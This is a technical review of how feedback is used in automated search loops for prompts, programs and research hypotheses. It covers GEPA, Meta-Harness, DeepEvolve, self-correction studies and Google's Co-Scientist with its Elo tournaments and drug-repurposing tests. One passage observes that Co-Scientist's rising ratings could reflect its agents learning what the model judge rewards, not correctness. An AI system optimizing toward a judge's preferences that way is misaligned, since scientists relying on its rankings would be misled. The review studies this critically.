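The first three kinds of feedback come from running the candidate, so they are as reliable as the scorer, but a critic can be wrong. Per-case scores can give the model much more information than a single total. With 24 pass-or-fail cases, a total can take 25 values, while the list of results can take 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) applies the same idea to the parts of a program, recording results for each one because an overall score doesn't show which of several interacting parts to fix.

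### Full traces against summaries

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of feedback in a search for harnesses, programs that decide what a model stores and sees. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the harnesses, which helped a model classify texts.

| What the agent could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
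| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

On the search cases, the median harness written with traces scored higher than the best one written without them. On held-out cases, the selected harness reached 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. *MoMHa* (2026) found the same pattern in its own search, where the best accuracy was 57.0% with traces, against 41.0% and 34.9% without them. Its explanation is that a summary hides which of several model calls caused a failure, so the next revision rewrites too much.

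Traces are long, however. In the largest setting Lee and colleagues studied, testing one candidate produced up to 10 million tokens, so their agent looked through the files with ordinary search commands. A loop that builds a fixed prompt has to choose a few failing cases instead.

### GEPA: reflecting on a few examples at a time

GEPA uses traces to improve the prompts of an existing AI system, such as one that answers questions by searching documents. The method first appeared in *GEPA* (2025), and Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) presented the final version at the ICLR conference. It works as follows:

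1. Score the starting prompt on every validation case and put it in the pool.
2. Pick a parent from the pool.
3. Run the parent on a few training examples, three by default, and collect the traces along with the evaluator's comments.
4. Ask a model to work out from these what went wrong and to write a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same examples, and discard it if it does no better than its parent.
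6. Otherwise score it on all the validation cases and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation average.

Step 2 uses a Pareto rule. GEPA finds the highest score that any prompt has reached on each validation case and keeps the prompts that reach it on at least one case. It then removes any prompt that another one matches or beats everywhere, and picks a parent with probability proportional to the number of cases it leads. Suppose the pool holds four prompts:

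| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 | Average | Chance of being parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0% |
| R | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 33% |
| S | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0% |

Q ties for the lead on cases 2 and 3, but P is at least as good on every case. S has the second-best average but leads on no case. R has the worst average but gets a third of the draws because it is the only prompt that solves case 6 well.

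### GEPA's results

The main comparisons are with MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and solved examples to put in the prompt, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model's weights. The table gives average scores over six tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not run |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
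| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA, also merging prompts from separate lines | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, by 6 points on average and up to 19. On the sixth, the AIME-2025 mathematics contest, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts (runs of the system on one example). That figure comes from an instruction-following task on which GEPA raised the starting score by only 1.7 points and GRPO lowered it. Across all six tasks, GEPA averaged 3,936 rollouts and GRPO 24,000, about six times as many.

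The evolved prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, so they cost less to run. They also worked on a model other than the one they were evolved with. Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 did by optimizing prompts on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

The ablation of the selection rule used Qwen3 8B on four tasks. Always revising the best prompt gained 6.05 points over the starting prompts, keeping the top four gained 5.11, and the Pareto rule gained 12.44. The Pareto rule beat the best-only rule on every task, by 4 to 8 points. Best-only search was hard to beat in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but each of their problems has a single score, so a Pareto rule would have no separate scores to compare.

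GEPA can also search for solutions to particular problems if the user supplies those problems as both the training and the validation cases. In an early test, GPT-4o wrote code for an AMD chip, and the code was scored by how fully it used the chip's vector units. The average score was 4.25% with ten rounds of revision per program and 30.52% with GEPA. Part of the gain may come from technical manuals rather than from reflection, because GEPA's feedback included manual sections matched to the error messages, and retrieving manuals without GEPA reached 16.33%.

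Tests by other groups have had mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a GEPA run that raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). Part of the gain came from teaching the model the expected answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals. In Lee and colleagues' harness search, GEPA's best candidate reached 40.2%, while best-of-N reached 44.2% with the same number of tests.

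### How much feedback matters once the loop keeps its best candidate

GEPA changes the feedback and the choice of parent together. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, varied them separately in 1,750 runs. In some runs the model always revised the seed, and in others it revised the best candidate so far. Each run could test candidates on the full search set only 8 times for prompts and 12 times for code. The table shows held-out accuracy averaged over seven tasks. GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the revisions and carried out the prompts.

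| Feedback in each round | Always revising the seed | Revising the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | not run |
| First four failures | 0.633 | 0.946 |
| Four failures chosen to differ | 0.694 | 0.940 |
| Four random cases, passed or failed | 0.686 | 0.886 |
| Summary of all failures, expected answers optional | 0.671 | 0.864 |
| Summary of all failures, expected answers required | 0.789 | 0.928 |

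Building on the best candidate helped more than any improvement in feedback. Once a revision fixes some cases, they drop off the failure list and new ones take their place. On the five tasks where the seed left room to improve, the failure lists covered 46% to 86% of the search cases over a whole run when revisions built on the best candidate, but contained the same four cases every time when revisions returned to the seed. The full summary gave better results in the first two rounds, but the plain list of failures had caught up by round four. *AdaGEPA* (2026) similarly reports that feedback aimed at a prompt's weaknesses improved early candidates but did not reliably improve the final best.

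Five of the seven tasks had hidden rules that the model could learn only from feedback, which favours gradual accumulation. On two public benchmarks, building on the best candidate added 0.088 on average, compared with 0.238 on the original seven tasks.

Narrow feedback can be worse than none. One task was to write code that reads durations such as "1h 30m". Starting from the seed with no feedback, GPT-4.1 mini wrote fairly general code and scored 0.633. When it saw the same four failures each time, it wrote code for those formats, dropped others and scored 0.562. Claude Haiku 5.5's score fell from 0.954 to 0.863.

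How the model uses the feedback also matters. On a task with 12 categories of banking query, the category names appeared only in the feedback, and the plain loop scored 0.372 while GEPA scored 0.664. GEPA's instructions tell the model to copy task-specific facts into the new prompt. When Yang and Shi added a sentence with the same instruction to the plain loop, it scored 0.856 with 43% of GEPA's tokens. On a translation task whose seed prompt already listed every category, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592. Yang and Shi wrote the sentence after studying the failed banking runs, so the banking result shows that copying facts can fix this problem but not how often the problem occurs.

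Reflection took only 2% to 15% of GEPA's tokens and testing took the rest, so doubling the length of the feedback would raise the total by at most about 15%.

### DeepEvolve: literature research and debugging

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepEvolve, which adds web research to a program search. The system uses OpenAI models and keeps its programs in an island population and a MAP-Elites grid. In each round, one model writes research questions, a second searches the web for answers, and a third turns the findings into a proposal with pseudo-code. A coding model then edits the program, which may span several files. If the program crashes, a debugging model uses the error messages to try to repair it, up to a set limit such as five attempts. A program that still fails scores zero.

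DeepEvolve improved the starting program on all nine tasks, which ranged from predicting the properties of molecules to matching phrases in patents. Four of the gains were under 3%. The largest, 666%, was on packing 26 to 32 circles, where the starting program had been written for 26 and often produced invalid layouts for other numbers of circles.

The ablation of literature research covered two tasks. On molecular prediction, the search raised the score from 0.791 to 0.815 with research and to 0.797 without it. Without research, the best program appeared in the first generation, and later changes did not improve on it.

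On circle packing the scores were 2.735 and 2.981, but the second figure, supposedly an average over sizes 26 to 32, is doubtful. The best known sum for 32 circles is about 2.94, and fewer circles can't beat the best 32-circle layout, because a tiny extra circle always fits into some gap. A true average of 2.981 would break the records at several sizes by a wide margin. More likely, the scorer accepted some invalid layouts or the average was calculated differently. Only one task is left as good evidence for the research step, with a gain of 0.018.

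Debugging raised the share of working programs from 54% to 100% on circle packing, from 36% to 74% on finding cell nuclei in images, and from 13% to 99% on predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. But on the vaccine task, having nearly eight times as many working programs improved the score by only 0.39%, partly because many of them exceeded the 30-minute time limit. The paper doesn't measure final scores without the debugger.

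Literature research can also include looking up the answer itself, as in *EvoDuet*'s query for the known packing. A score reached that way is weak evidence of how well the search method works.

### Criticism without an outside check

In all these systems, something outside the model tests each revision. The objection to written criticism applies when the model judges its own answer without such a test. The argument is that if the model could recognise the mistake, it might not have made it.

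Let a be the share of first answers that are right, w the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and c the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after revision is a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w, which is higher than a only if

w/c > a/(1 − a).

For revision to raise accuracy, a model that starts at 50% has to be more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, and a model that starts at 95.5% has to be 21 times as likely.

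The early evidence was negative. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When they used the correct answers to stop the model from revising answers that were already right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. They also found that some published gains from self-correction came from a weak first prompt. On a writing task, one call with a better prompt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

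A scorer gives a search loop the same protection, because the loop keeps the parent whenever the revision scores lower. A bad critic wastes tokens but can't lower the best score. In circle packing, the scorer can provide this protection without knowing the best layout.

Tests on newer models suggest that the outcome depends on the task. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and graded the answers against checklists. With five turns and no guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points to reach 31.3%, GPT-5 ended at 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the prompt named the checklist items that an answer had missed, most large models scored above 90%. Since the same checklist was used for grading, this feedback came close to telling the models the answers, but the result shows that they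 could make a correction once told what to correct.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more favourable, reporting gains both with and without outside resources, although they were steadier with them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that each revision fixed and spoiled, as a percentage of all questions. SAT problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and BBEH is a set of hard reasoning questions.

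| Model and task | Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open questions | 35.3 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |

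Solutions to SAT problems are hard to find but easy to check, so the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Self-criticism worked best on these problems, but a search loop would need it least there, because a few lines of code could do the same check without error. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the extra calls for fresh attempts.

Weak models may have the most to gain. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a separate critic step raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 55.6% to 58.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 27.5% to 32.5% on another. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot supply missing knowledge. According to another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026),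 almost every new system bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models that received high-quality outside feedback over several rounds stopped improving before they reached the accuracy the feedback should have allowed. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) notes that such results don't separate how well a model uses feedback from how good its first draft was.

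### What to put into the feedback

The safest default is to show the model a few raw failures from the current best candidate, each with its input, the candidate's output and the expected answer or grading rule. In Yang and Shi's runs, passing cases took up space without helping. A summary of all failures is worth including in the first two rounds, or when every revision starts from the seed, as long as it keeps the expected answers or grading rules. On a customer-support task, 125 of 156 summaries had lost the grading rules, and accuracy was 0.519 with summaries and 0.981 with raw failures.

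If the candidate is a prompt and the feedback reveals facts that the prompt lacks, such as category names, the model should be told to copy them in. This instruction should be left out if the prompt is already complete. For programs, the feedback should include the error message and the part of the trace where the failure happened. Literature searches are best saved for when the model's own ideas run out.

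### Signs of a harmful critic

A critic may be doing harm if the candidates grow longer while their scores stay flat. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models. Length alone isn't evidence of harm, though. On the durations task, runs that built on their best program scored far higher than runs that returned to the seed, and they ended with an average of 4,296 characters of code, compared with 1,139.

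A revision rate near 100% is another warning sign. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues in the word game Codenames, it changed them in about 99% of turns, replacing good clues along with bad ones, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Counting how many cases each revision fixes and how many it breaks will show this problem while the total score is still level.

The most direct way to test whether the critic helps is to leave it out of some calls at random and compare how often the revisions beat their parents. If the critic cuts that rate from 20% to 10%, about 200 calls with it and 200 without will usually be enough to show the difference. Late in a run, when the rates may be 1% and 2%, the test takes about 2,300 of each, so it is better to run it near the start.

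## Ranking candidates when nothing can compute a score

A critic can point out what is wrong with a hypothesis, but a search loop must also decide which hypotheses to keep. The real test of a research hypothesis is an experiment that may take months, and no short program can replace it. Google's Co-Scientist therefore has a model compare hypotheses two at a time and turns the results into a ranking.

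### Six agents and a supervisor

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe the system as a team of agents, each a language model with its own prompts and, in some cases, tools such as web search. In their tests the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, which newer Gemini models have since replaced. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. A Supervisor agent turns it into a plan with preferences, criteria and constraints, then hands out tasks to six other agents:

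- **Generation** writes hypotheses. It works from papers it finds on the web, or simulates a discussion among experts that opens with three proposals and usually ends after three to five turns with one refined hypothesis.
- **Reflection** is the critic. A quick review without web search discards obvious failures. A full review searches the literature, and a deeper one splits the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each separately.
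- **Ranking** is the model judge. It runs a tournament of matches between pairs of hypotheses.
- **Proximity** estimates how similar the hypotheses are, so that the tournament can pair similar ones and the system can remove duplicates.
- **Evolution** writes new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones by combining them, simplifying them, filling gaps from the literature or deliberately departing from them.
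- **Meta-review** summarises the criticisms that keep recurring, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

Each new hypothesis triggers a review, after which it enters the tournament. When the queue is empty, the Supervisor schedules more matches. If the hypotheses have stopped improving, it runs Evolution on the top five. The run ends when it reaches a limit on hypotheses or on matches per hypothesis, and Meta-review then writes an overview of the top ten for the scientist.

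Evolution adds each rewritten hypothesis to the tournament as a new candidate instead of overwriting the original, so a bad rewrite can't replace a good one without winning matches. A scorer protects a program search in much the same way, but here the protection depends on how accurately the judge compares hypotheses.

### One hypothesis from draft to rewriting

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the process with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The goal was a new explanation of ALS involving the nuclear pore, through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus, along with a feasible experiment.

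Generation produced the hypothesis that cell stress causes chemical tags to attach to two nuclear pore proteins, Nup98 and Nup62. The tagged proteins then trap TDP-43, a protein that forms clumps in most ALS cases, and the trapped TDP-43 disrupts traffic through the pore. To test this, researchers would stress motor neurons grown from the stem cells of ALS patients and healthy people.

Reflection found that earlier papers had already linked stress, TDP-43 and faulty transport, but that the trapping step was new. It also found that the hypothesis didn't explain why ALS mainly affects motor neurons, or whether the trapping comes before the other signs of the disease. The deeper review listed the assumptions one by one and found strong support for the claim that stress changes such tags on proteins in general, but the full review noted that nobody had shown this for these two proteins.

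The tournament paired the pore hypothesis with a rival hypothesis that the integrated stress response, normally a cell's reaction to damage, starts the disease. Three simulated experts debated the two. One asked whether the trapping differed from the already known misplacement of TDP-43. Another called the rival a high-risk, high-reward idea without enough evidence. The experts chose the pore hypothesis, partly because its experiments are standard and many of the antibodies can be bought. The plan had listed novelty and feasibility as criteria, and feasibility weighed heavily in this match.

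The winning text was itself a revision. According to its rationale, it narrows an earlier idea about TDP-43 separating into droplets to two named proteins and two kinds of tag. For a further rewrite, Evolution's feasibility prompt requires a summary of recent findings and successful methods, an argument for how current technology can test the idea, and a simpler, more practical version that is still new. One obvious improvement, raised in the debate, is to compare motor neurons with other cell types.

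The meta-review step then summarised the flaws that recurred across the ALS hypotheses. Many did not separate cause from consequence, did not explain why motor neurons are affected most, or included premature claims to have found the "key switch". Later prompts include this feedback, which should help the agents avoid repeating these mistakes. It also teaches them what the reviewers like.

### How a match changes a rating

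Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses with Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If hypothesis A has rating Rₐ and hypothesis B has R_b, the expected result for A is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400)).

After the match, A's rating becomes

R′ = R + K(S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. New hypotheses start at 1200. Assume K = 32, a common value in chess.

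Suppose the pore hypothesis and its rival are both new, and the pore hypothesis wins. E = 0.5 for each, so the pore hypothesis gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and rises to 1216, while its rival falls to 1184. If the pore hypothesis next beats a newcomer at 1200, its expected result is 0.523, so it gains 15.3 points. Beating a much weaker opponent earns less. A hypothesis at 1400 gains only 7.7 points for beating one at 1200 but loses 24.3 if the judge prefers the lower-rated one.

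Ratings take many matches to settle. Suppose Evolution writes a hypothesis that would beat a field of 1200-rated opponents 76% of the time, so its rating should be 1400. It starts at 1200 and needs about 17 matches to get halfway. Even after many matches with K = 32, the rating of a hypothesis that is exactly as good as its opponents varies around 1200 with a standard deviation of about 53 points, so a gap of 50 points between two hypotheses means little. Matches also use many tokens when each one is a debate of several turns. Co-Scientist saves tokens by giving new and top-ranked hypotheses priority, and by holding full debates only near the top. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single-turn comparison.

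The formulas use only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would leave every expected result unchanged. A rating of 1500 therefore measures only how a hypothesis does against this pool with this judge, and a mediocre hypothesis can reach a high rating in a poor pool. More matches can't correct a judge's mistake. If A is true and B is false but the judge prefers B 60% of the time, the ratings settle with B about 70 points ahead, and further matches only make that gap more certain.

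Elo also assumes that each hypothesis has a single strength. A judge that weighs novelty in one match and feasibility in the next may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no list of ratings can represent that cycle.

### Testing the agents separately

Gottweis and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of problems with known answers. The first was the hardest part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. For the second, the agents had to rediscover a hypothesis from each of 200 papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv after the model's training data ended. Several results use the AUC, which is the chance that a correct idea receives a higher review score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

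| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection gains web search | Novelty score out of 10 for published ideas (lower is right) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Reflection gains web search | Correctness score out of 10 for the same ideas | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Reflection gains web search | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution rewrites the answers | Correct top answers on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
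| Evolution rewrites the hypotheses | Quality score out of 10 on recent papers | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Meta-review guides the reviews | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Meta-review guides the reviews | AUC on recent papers | 0.521 | 0.597 |

The novelty result is the clearest. Without search, the critic judged published ideas to be new, and the confidence intervals of the novelty scores with and without search are far apart. The rise in the correctness score is weaker evidence, because the search had no date limit and could find the paper that the idea came from, which would not exist for an unpublished hypothesis.

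Evolution gained six of 134 questions on GPQA, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11. The 0.9-point gain in quality on recent papers has an interval of 0.05 to 1.7, which only just excludes zero. The Meta-review agent's improvement on GPQA is tiny. On the recent papers, which are closer to the system's real task, the unaided reviews were close to guessing and the guided ones were somewhat better.

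The Ranking agent was tested with a simple prompt that asks which idea is better and with the prompt that simulates a debate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two were equally accurate on 2,000 ordinary matches, but the debate prompt did better on 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas. It also nearly removed the model's bias toward whichever idea came second. These results are a good reason to use debates when comparing highly rated ideas.

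The evidence for the Generation and Proximity agents is indirect. No single generation method dominated among the correct hypotheses, and pairs that the Proximity agent rated as similar also had similar quality scores. These results show that the agents do roughly what their names suggest, but not how much worse the final hypotheses would be without them.

### Rising ratings over 203 research goals

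Gottweis and colleagues used 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, to test whether hypotheses improve during a run. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten equal groups by creation time. The best rating and the average of the top ten both rose from the earliest group to the latest, with no sign of levelling off. Because the groups were equal in size, the later ones did not rate higher merely by containing more hypotheses.

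The increase shows that the system gets better at producing hypotheses that its own judge rates highly. The Meta-review agent passes the judge's criticisms to the agents that write hypotheses, so this would happen even if the judge rewarded the wrong qualities. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

To test whether the ratings tracked correctness, they ran GPQA questions as research goals. Higher-rated answers were correct more often on average, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is evidence for the judge, but only on exam questions with a fixed list of options. A model may recognise the right answer to such a question far more easily than it can predict the outcome of an experiment nobody has run.

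### Fifteen expert goals and eleven expert judgements

Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 hard research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. These guesses entered a tournament with answers from Co-Scientist, two Gemini models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1. Co-Scientist's rating eventually passed all the others. When it started from an expert's guess, its rewritten versions ended up ahead of the hypotheses it had produced alone. But the newer reasoning models were competitive with far less computation, and giving each of them as many tokens as Co-Scientist would have been a harder test.

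Gemini models both wrote and judged the hypotheses, so the rankings could favour Gemini's style or miss mistakes that Gemini tends to make. The best evidence against this is a separate test in which four models, two of them from OpenAI, ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, two Gemini models and o1. All four ranked Co-Scientist's output highest. This makes it less likely that Gemini judges were simply favouring Gemini's output, although models from different families may all tend to rank long, detailed proposals higher.

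The experts themselves then ranked the same four systems on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system had written which answer. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. It also had the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

The ranking gives almost no support to the claim that experts preferred the AI co-scientist. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random without ties, each system would have an expected average rank of 2.5, and the best-placed one would have reached 2.36 or better about 98% of the time. The error bars in the published chart look reassuringly short because they show "probable errors", which by convention cover only about half of the likely range. Gottweis and colleagues call the evaluation small and say that reliable conclusions need further studies.

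In a larger clinical review, nine cancer and blood specialists from one institution read 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer, laid out like grant applications. They mostly agreed that the proposals were sound on 15 criteria, and the ratings of two separate groups correlated at 0.745. However, a clinician had already removed the implausible proposals, and the reviewers saw no proposals by people or simpler systems for comparison.

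### Leukaemia drugs in the laboratory

Laboratory tests evaluate candidates without the judge. The largest set was on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. It began with a search through 2,300 drugs and 34 cancer types. The system gave each proposed pairing of drug and cancer a review score from 1 to 5, and Gottweis and colleagues kept those with at least 4. They also required strong evidence from DepMap, a public database of which genes cancer cells need to survive, that the drug's target mattered in that cancer.

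Oncologists then received 30 top-ranked AML candidates and picked five. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Binimetinib inhibited three of four AML cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, and it took far higher concentrations to inhibit the non-leukaemia control cells.

Three successes in five tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as drugs that the oncologists would have chosen without the system. The 60% is therefore the success rate of the model, database and experts together, and nobody can tell from this experiment how much each contributed. The model's contribution was not trivial, since pairings with higher review scores also had higher DepMap scores across about 40,000 pairs. But DepMap is public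 and many papers use it, so the correlation may partly reflect the model's training data.

In a stricter test, the system looked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML and received neither DepMap scores nor expert feedback. Experts selected three drugs from its list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. The table shows the concentration of KIRA6 that halves each cell line's viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

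| Cell line | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) | Strength relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 | 18 times |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 | 1.25 times |
| TK6 (control, not AML) | 180 | 1 |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 | 0.21 times |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 | 0.10 times |

The 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control is promising, but KG-1a was the only one of four AML lines in which the drug was clearly selective. Co-Scientist had predicted that a different line, MOLM-13, would be especially vulnerable because of its FLT3-ITD mutation. MOLM-13 was the least sensitive line, needing almost ten times as much of the drug as the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues now suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a, but they proposed this after seeing the result, and it needs its own test.

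The system's reviewer had given the MOLM-13 proposal a correctness score of 4. It also advised testing more cell lines, which led closer to the useful result than the hypothesis did. KIRA6 is also a doubtful case of "repurposing", since according to the proposal the compound has not gone through clinical trials.

Finally, the team tested whether seven drug combinations proposed by Co-Scientist were synergistic, meaning that their effect was greater than the separate drugs would predict. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two in both. Two of the seven combinations contained three drugs, and for those the heatmaps show the best result over all doses of the third drug. This can exaggerate the effect, just as picking a winner from noisy scores can. If the third drug was tested at eight doses and did nothing, the largest of the eight measurements would still be about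 1.4 standard deviations above zero on average.

### Liver fibrosis and a bacterial puzzle

For liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to liver failure, Co-Scientist proposed proteins that control gene activity as new targets, and experts chose three from the top of its list. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells, without poisoning the cells. US regulators have approved one of these drugs, vorinostat, for a cancer.

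The third case was a question whose answer the scientists already knew. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, carry their DNA in a protein shell called a capsid and use a tail to attach to a bacterium. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs) are stretches of DNA that build their own capsids and can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had wanted to know how the same cf-PICI could turn up in very different species of bacteria. They had shown in experiments that cf-PICIs can use the tails of many different phages, but had not yet published this. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked the question. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails to widen their range of hosts.

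The answer was unpublished, so the model can't simply have remembered it, and it came top, so the judge had ranked it correctly. But this is one question, and the scientists knew when they posed it that it had an answer. The critic also assessed other hypotheses generously. In an example on the same question, it listed several observations supporting an explanation that relied partly on small membrane bubbles released by bacteria.

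### How much the literature already contained

Outside critics soon questioned how much of this the system had discovered rather than read. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that, for the cf-PICI question, the system had been given a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group described cf-PICIs taking tails from phages. Penadés replied that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces that the system put together. In the same article, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that the liver drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

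Combining the published findings was still useful, since specialists had needed experiments to reach the same conclusion. But the prompt contained so much of the answer that the case is better evidence of that skill than of discovery from scratch. Gottweis and colleagues do not report what a single call to the same model with the same background would have produced for the liver targets or the cf-PICI question. That comparison would help to show whether the tournament was necessary.

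Binimetinib had also been tested before, in a trial that found limited benefit from the drug alone in patients with relapsed or resistant AML. Gottweis and colleagues answer that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as a first treatment for newly diagnosed patients. Yet when they later gave the system a checklist of clinical factors, it recommended the drug for older or frail patients with relapsed or resistant disease, a group close to the one in the earlier trial. A model can write a plausible case for either group, so only a trial can show which one benefits.

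On KIRA6, they point out that Co-Scientist's own novelty review had found earlier work on IRE1α in AML and rated the idea only moderately new. That reply is fair and fits the finding that web search makes novelty reviews much more accurate. Even with search, a review can miss earlier work, because the system reads mainly open-access papers and rarely sees negative results, which often go unpublished.

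Independent replication is difficult. The scientists who led the liver and cf-PICI work also co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper. Gottweis and colleagues published the prompts and pseudocode but not the source code, so outsiders can test the system itself only if Google gives them access.

### Newer systems bring results back into the loop

The obvious way to correct a fallible judge is to let experimental results override it, which is easiest in fields where the experiments are programs.

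*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research on AI that generates up to 21 ideas, ranks them in an Elo tournament, turns the winner into a full proposal, and then writes and runs the code. The system also keeps two memories that carry over to later projects. One stores promising directions from the top three ideas, along with directions that failed. A direction counts as failed if the system can't produce working code within its budget, or if a model judges from the results that the new method did worse than the baseline. The other stores data-processing and training methods that worked.

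A version without the memory of directions lost to the full system in 80% of comparisons on novelty and 83% on feasibility. Gemini 3 Flash judged the ideas, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Human annotators also compared the full system with four rivals and largely agreed with the model judge. On a scale where 100 means winning every comparison, the model judge gave the full system average leads of 83, 29, 46 and 55, and the annotators gave it 84, 34, 49 and 51. This is good evidence that a model can stand in for a human reader of research ideas. However, the model and the annotators judged only text, and neither had to predict what would happen when someone tried the idea.

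Carrying out the ideas was much harder. With the memory of working methods, the share of attempts that produced valid results rose from 34% to 45% on average across four stages of the experiments. At the stage that implements the new idea, which had already won a tournament, the share rose only from 20.3% to 21.6%.

Lyu and colleagues also submitted six papers written by the system to ICAIS 2025, a conference for AI-generated research. All six were accepted, in a track with a 32% acceptance rate, and one won the best paper award. That would be very unlikely by luck. But the researchers chose which six ideas to develop, and the reviewers, some of them AI, were again judging papers rather than later success.

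*CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a system for biological research, goes further by letting results change the ranking during a single study. It keeps competing analyses as separate branches, along with the evidence for each. A result must pass a review before it can affect the ranking, since code can run without errors and still produce a misleading number. The system can also re-evaluate unchanged candidates when new evidence arrives, and it keeps sound negative results in the record to guide the search.

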